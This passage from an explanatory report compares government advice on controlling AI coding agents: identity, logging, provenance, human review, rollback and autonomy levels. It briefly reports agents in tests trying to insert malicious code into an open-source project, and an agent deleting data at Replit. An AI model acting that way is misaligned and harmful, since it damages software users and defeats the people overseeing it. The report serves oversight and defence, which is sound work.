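By August, after several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions, the NCSC had more specific advice. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from a British accountancy body, reports that some agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project in tests by the UK AI Security Institute during that period. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August recommends a distinct identity for each agent, short-lived credentials where possible, and a named person responsible for the agent's operations. It also advises against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework.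 CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should log and audit what agents do, so that they can attribute each action to a system or user.

The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to stop an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the network and the model. This could limit the damage when an agent is deleting data or attacking a website, but it doesn't help with a fault like the surviving logins, which was discovered weeks after the agent had finished.

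### The US defence department's levels of autonomy

The most detailed advice on coding agents comes from the US defence department, now called the Department of War (DoW). Its *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, which the department calls a "play", defines six levels of autonomy. A team chooses the level for each task, so one developer might use several in a day.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
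|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice | Decide for themselves |
| 1 | Draft code, plans and other text | Review the draft and make the changes by hand |
| 2 | Propose a diff with a test plan | Approve or reject the proposal, and apply it |
| 3 | Run commands in a limited environment, such as a sandbox | Monitor the work, and roll it back if necessary |
| 4 | Open a pull request | Review it and decide whether to merge |
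| 5 | Merge and deploy | Monitor, and deal with exceptions |

The department recommends levels 1 and 2 for broad use. It advises teams whose data is rated above Impact Level 2 for sensitivity to start with levels 0 and 1. It doesn't recommend level 5 for most environments, and would require formal governance and executive authorisation for it. A working group is reviewing these levels, partly because they may not suit agents that work unattended.

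Routine updates to outside libraries get level 4, but the department tells teams to escalate updates that touch a security library. "Replace the login library" can look like a routine update, so whether anyone escalates it depends on whether the company has marked the login library as a security library.

For multi-agent systems, the department wants the log entry for each action to include the original objective, the agent that gave the instruction, and the tool or resource used. It also wants a log entry for every sub-agent that another agent starts. With this information, an investigator could trace an edit by the website sub-agent back to Maria's instruction without guessing from times or file names.

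Its review rules also suit the login replacement better than those of the other texts do. Under them, when one agent divides a job among others, a person should approve the plan before work begins and the combined result at the end. In the example, someone would have had to approve the switch from sessions to tokens in the plan, then decide whether the new login system as a whole did what the old one had. That person might still not have thought of the leaked password, but both approvals cover more than a single diff.

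The department warns that if reviewers fall behind, human review becomes "compliance theater", and it recommends tracking the ratio of reviews to AI output. This ratio can mislead, because a hurried approval counts the same as a careful one. The department's other measures include the share of AI-generated pull requests that reviewers reject and the amount of rework after merging. These would be better evidence of whether people are reading the code, although neither is conclusive.

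On provenance, the department wants teams to treat every AI-generated item, including tests, configuration files and documentation, as a supply-chain event when it enters a controlled repository. A draft instruction would add an AI bill of materials, which records the models, training data and behavioral definitions behind a piece of software. A company can easily list its own instruction files, but it can list the training data of a model it rents only if the vendor discloses it.

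### How the advice compares

The table covers the joint guidance, the Australian manual, the NCSC's advice and the US play.

| | Five Eyes | Australia | UK | US defence department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A distinct cryptographic identity for each agent | A unique identity and an entry in a register | A distinct identity and short-lived credentials | Narrow permissions, handled like those of a service account |
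| Logging | Unified logs that agents can't write to | Central logs of tool calls, external requests and outputs | Logs that attribute actions to a system or user | The objective, instructing agent and resource for each action |
| Provenance | Sources for key parts of an agent's answer, and a register of outside components | Issue links, build provenance and reproducible builds | Proof of a model's origin | Records for all AI-generated items, and a planned AI bill of materials |
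| Review | Human approval of high-impact actions | Peer review of critical and security-related components | AI review of all code, and human oversight of higher-risk activity | Human approval of plans, pull requests and outcomes |
| Rollback | Return to known-good agent behavior | Backups that nobody can alter or delete | An emergency stop | Rollback conditions set before the agent runs commands |

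The agencies agree most on identity. The US play's comparison with service accounts is a little unfortunate, though, because a shared account hides which agent acted. A team that follows the play should still give each agent its own account.

"Provenance" means something different in almost every column. The Australian controls cover the path from a request to a finished program, the British advice covers the model, and the US play covers both the model and its output. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a customer that it "follows government advice on provenance" even if it couldn't identify the instruction behind any line of code.

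The advice on rollback is the least useful for the login fault. Restoring an earlier version of the agent wouldn't repair the code it had already written. Protected backups would help the company recover the session table's structure, but the logins in it would be weeks out of date. None of the entries in that row addresses the order of changes, which determined whether the company could still roll back.

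### Whom the advice binds

None of these texts is a law that private companies must obey. The joint guidance is advice throughout, with a disclaimer that the material is general. The Australian Signals Directorate describes each new or amended control in the manual as a recommendation. However, a separate government policy, the Protective Security Policy Framework, requires Australian federal departments to apply the manual, with some room for judgement about risk.

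The UK's NCSC cannot enforce its advice. Its slide deck *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the agency as part of the government but not a policy department or a regulator. The NCSC's August advice is provisional, and formal guidance will replace it. The Canadian publication is guidance for organisations and doesn't create penalties.

The US play is written for the department's own software teams, the officials who oversee contractors, and programme managers. Most of its advice uses "should". Binding duties come from other sources, such as the department's risk management rules, which require AI tools to be authorised before teams use them. The AI bill of materials will become mandatory only if the department adopts the draft instruction.

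Any customer can make the advice compulsory for a supplier by putting it in a contract. A requirement for "comprehensive logging" would be hard to enforce because the parties could disagree about what it includes. The customer could much more easily check a clause that required the supplier to produce the instruction and name the agent, model and reviewer for any line of code within two working days.

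### Can a log be complete and still usable?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comprehensive logs, but they acknowledge that such logs are large, repetitive and poor at revealing what matters. They therefore recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps the critical information. But people often learn only after an incident which information was critical. When the login agent finished its run, the library error at event 180 would have looked like one of hundreds of routine failures, and a filter that removed them would have deleted the best explanation for the whole design.

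A company could follow both parts of the advice by using short event records for everyday searches and keeping the full text for as long as it usually takes to discover faults.

The agencies' advice to monitor agents' internal reasoning is harder to follow, because customers can log only what the vendor supplies. Anthropic's transcripts and exports leave out the model's thinking text.

The Australian manual also has a gap. ISM-2159 lists tool calls, external requests and outputs, but not prompts or the documents an agent read. A company could log all three and still have no record of Maria's instruction. The control also calls for enough detail to support an investigation, so a cautious reader would include the prompts, but a supplier trying to save money might not.

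ISM-2123 can also conflict with central logging, because it calls for the secure deletion of all prompts and outputs when a chat session is removed from an AI application. Suppose Maria deletes her old sessions the day after the run. The central log keeps the evidence if the control covers only the application's copy. But if it covers every copy, she could destroy the record of a security change with one click, probably without meaning to. A company should settle this in writing before an incident. One reasonable rule would let users clear sessions from their own screens but keep the logged copy for a fixed period, with access limited to a few people.

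### The low-risk limit and real coding agents

The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This would rule out much of what companies now do, including the Bun port, Meta's automatic merges, and the practice OWASP describes of developers giving agents all of their own permissions. Many companies are either ignoring the limit or interpreting "low risk" broadly.

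A company could cite the agencies' guidance either to expand its use of agents or to refuse to. The introduction to the joint guidance restricts agents to low-risk tasks, while the conclusion recommends beginning with such tasks and expanding step by step. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also encouraged organisations to start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

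If applied strictly, the limit would have barred the agent from working on the login replacement, because code that controls access is among the most sensitive parts of a business. The Canadian approach would have allowed the agent to do the work with extra review and testing. Under the US play, the agent could probably have opened the pull requests after someone escalated the task, but a person would have had to merge them.

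A company can also accidentally bypass the limit by scoring each pull request separately, since all eight look low risk. Even if it assesses whole tasks, somebody has to recognise the task's risk from a four-word instruction.

There is a good argument for a strict limit while methods for evaluating agents are immature, because a company that can't tell whether its agent is reliable shouldn't let it change sensitive code such as its login system. But human programmers write insecure code too. In a speech in March, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described manually produced software as "consistently vulnerable" and argued that well-designed AI tools could improve on it. So whether keeping agents out of sensitive code makes it safer depends on who writes the code instead, and how carefully.

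A limit on access is easier to apply than a limit on tasks. A company can let an agent edit login code in a test environment with fake customer data, while denying it access to the live database and permission to merge. These restrictions would have prevented a deletion like the one at Replit, but not the login fault, which passed every approval the company required.

### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

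The joint guidance supports its recommendations mainly with reasoning, invented scenarios and references to existing security frameworks. The agencies write that gaps in evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate the security of agents and their architectures. This is a reason to be cautious about agents, and equally about claims that a particular safeguard works.

The US play cites research on code quality. GitClear, a software analytics company, examined more than 200 million lines of code and found that projects using AI had more duplicated and rewritten code and less intensive human review. Google's DORA research programme found that quality after adopting AI was correlated with the design of oversight rather than the amount of AI use. Both findings are only correlations. For example, teams with carefully designed oversight may also hire better engineers or choose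 easier projects. Neither study, as the play describes it, measured whether anyone could trace a change.

Research outside the agencies' texts gives an uneven picture:

| Recommendation | Relevant evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep comprehensive logs | In Chen and colleagues' study, AI analysis found the decisive step more often with the full record | Full logs help, but most searches still fail |
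| Name someone responsible | In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, teams of agents with a safety lead caught more cases of sepsis | The lead was an agent, so the result may not apply to people |
| Have agents check one another | In the same experiment, mutual review didn't reliably help | Weakens the case for approval by several agents |
| Require human approval | Yu et al. found that people who reviewed agents' code approved more and commented less over time | Suggests that frequent approvals lose value |
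| Ask for build provenance | Attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance twice in 2026 | Provenance identifies the build, but doesn't make the source safe |

The last row is consistent with the manual, where the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that build provenance alone doesn't make software trustworthy. The third row poses more of a problem for the joint guidance. Approval by several agents is attractive because it takes up no one's time, but agents that share a model may miss the same errors.

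A company can test other recommendations on its own systems without a study. It can tell an agent in a test environment to delete yesterday's log, then check that the log is still there and that the request reached a person. The US play recommends similar tests with planted sensitive data to see whether an agent follows its instructions. To test traceability, an engineer could pick ten merged changes at random every month and try to find the instruction, agent, model and reviewer behind each one. A change that can't be traced would reveal a gap in the records before the company needs them.
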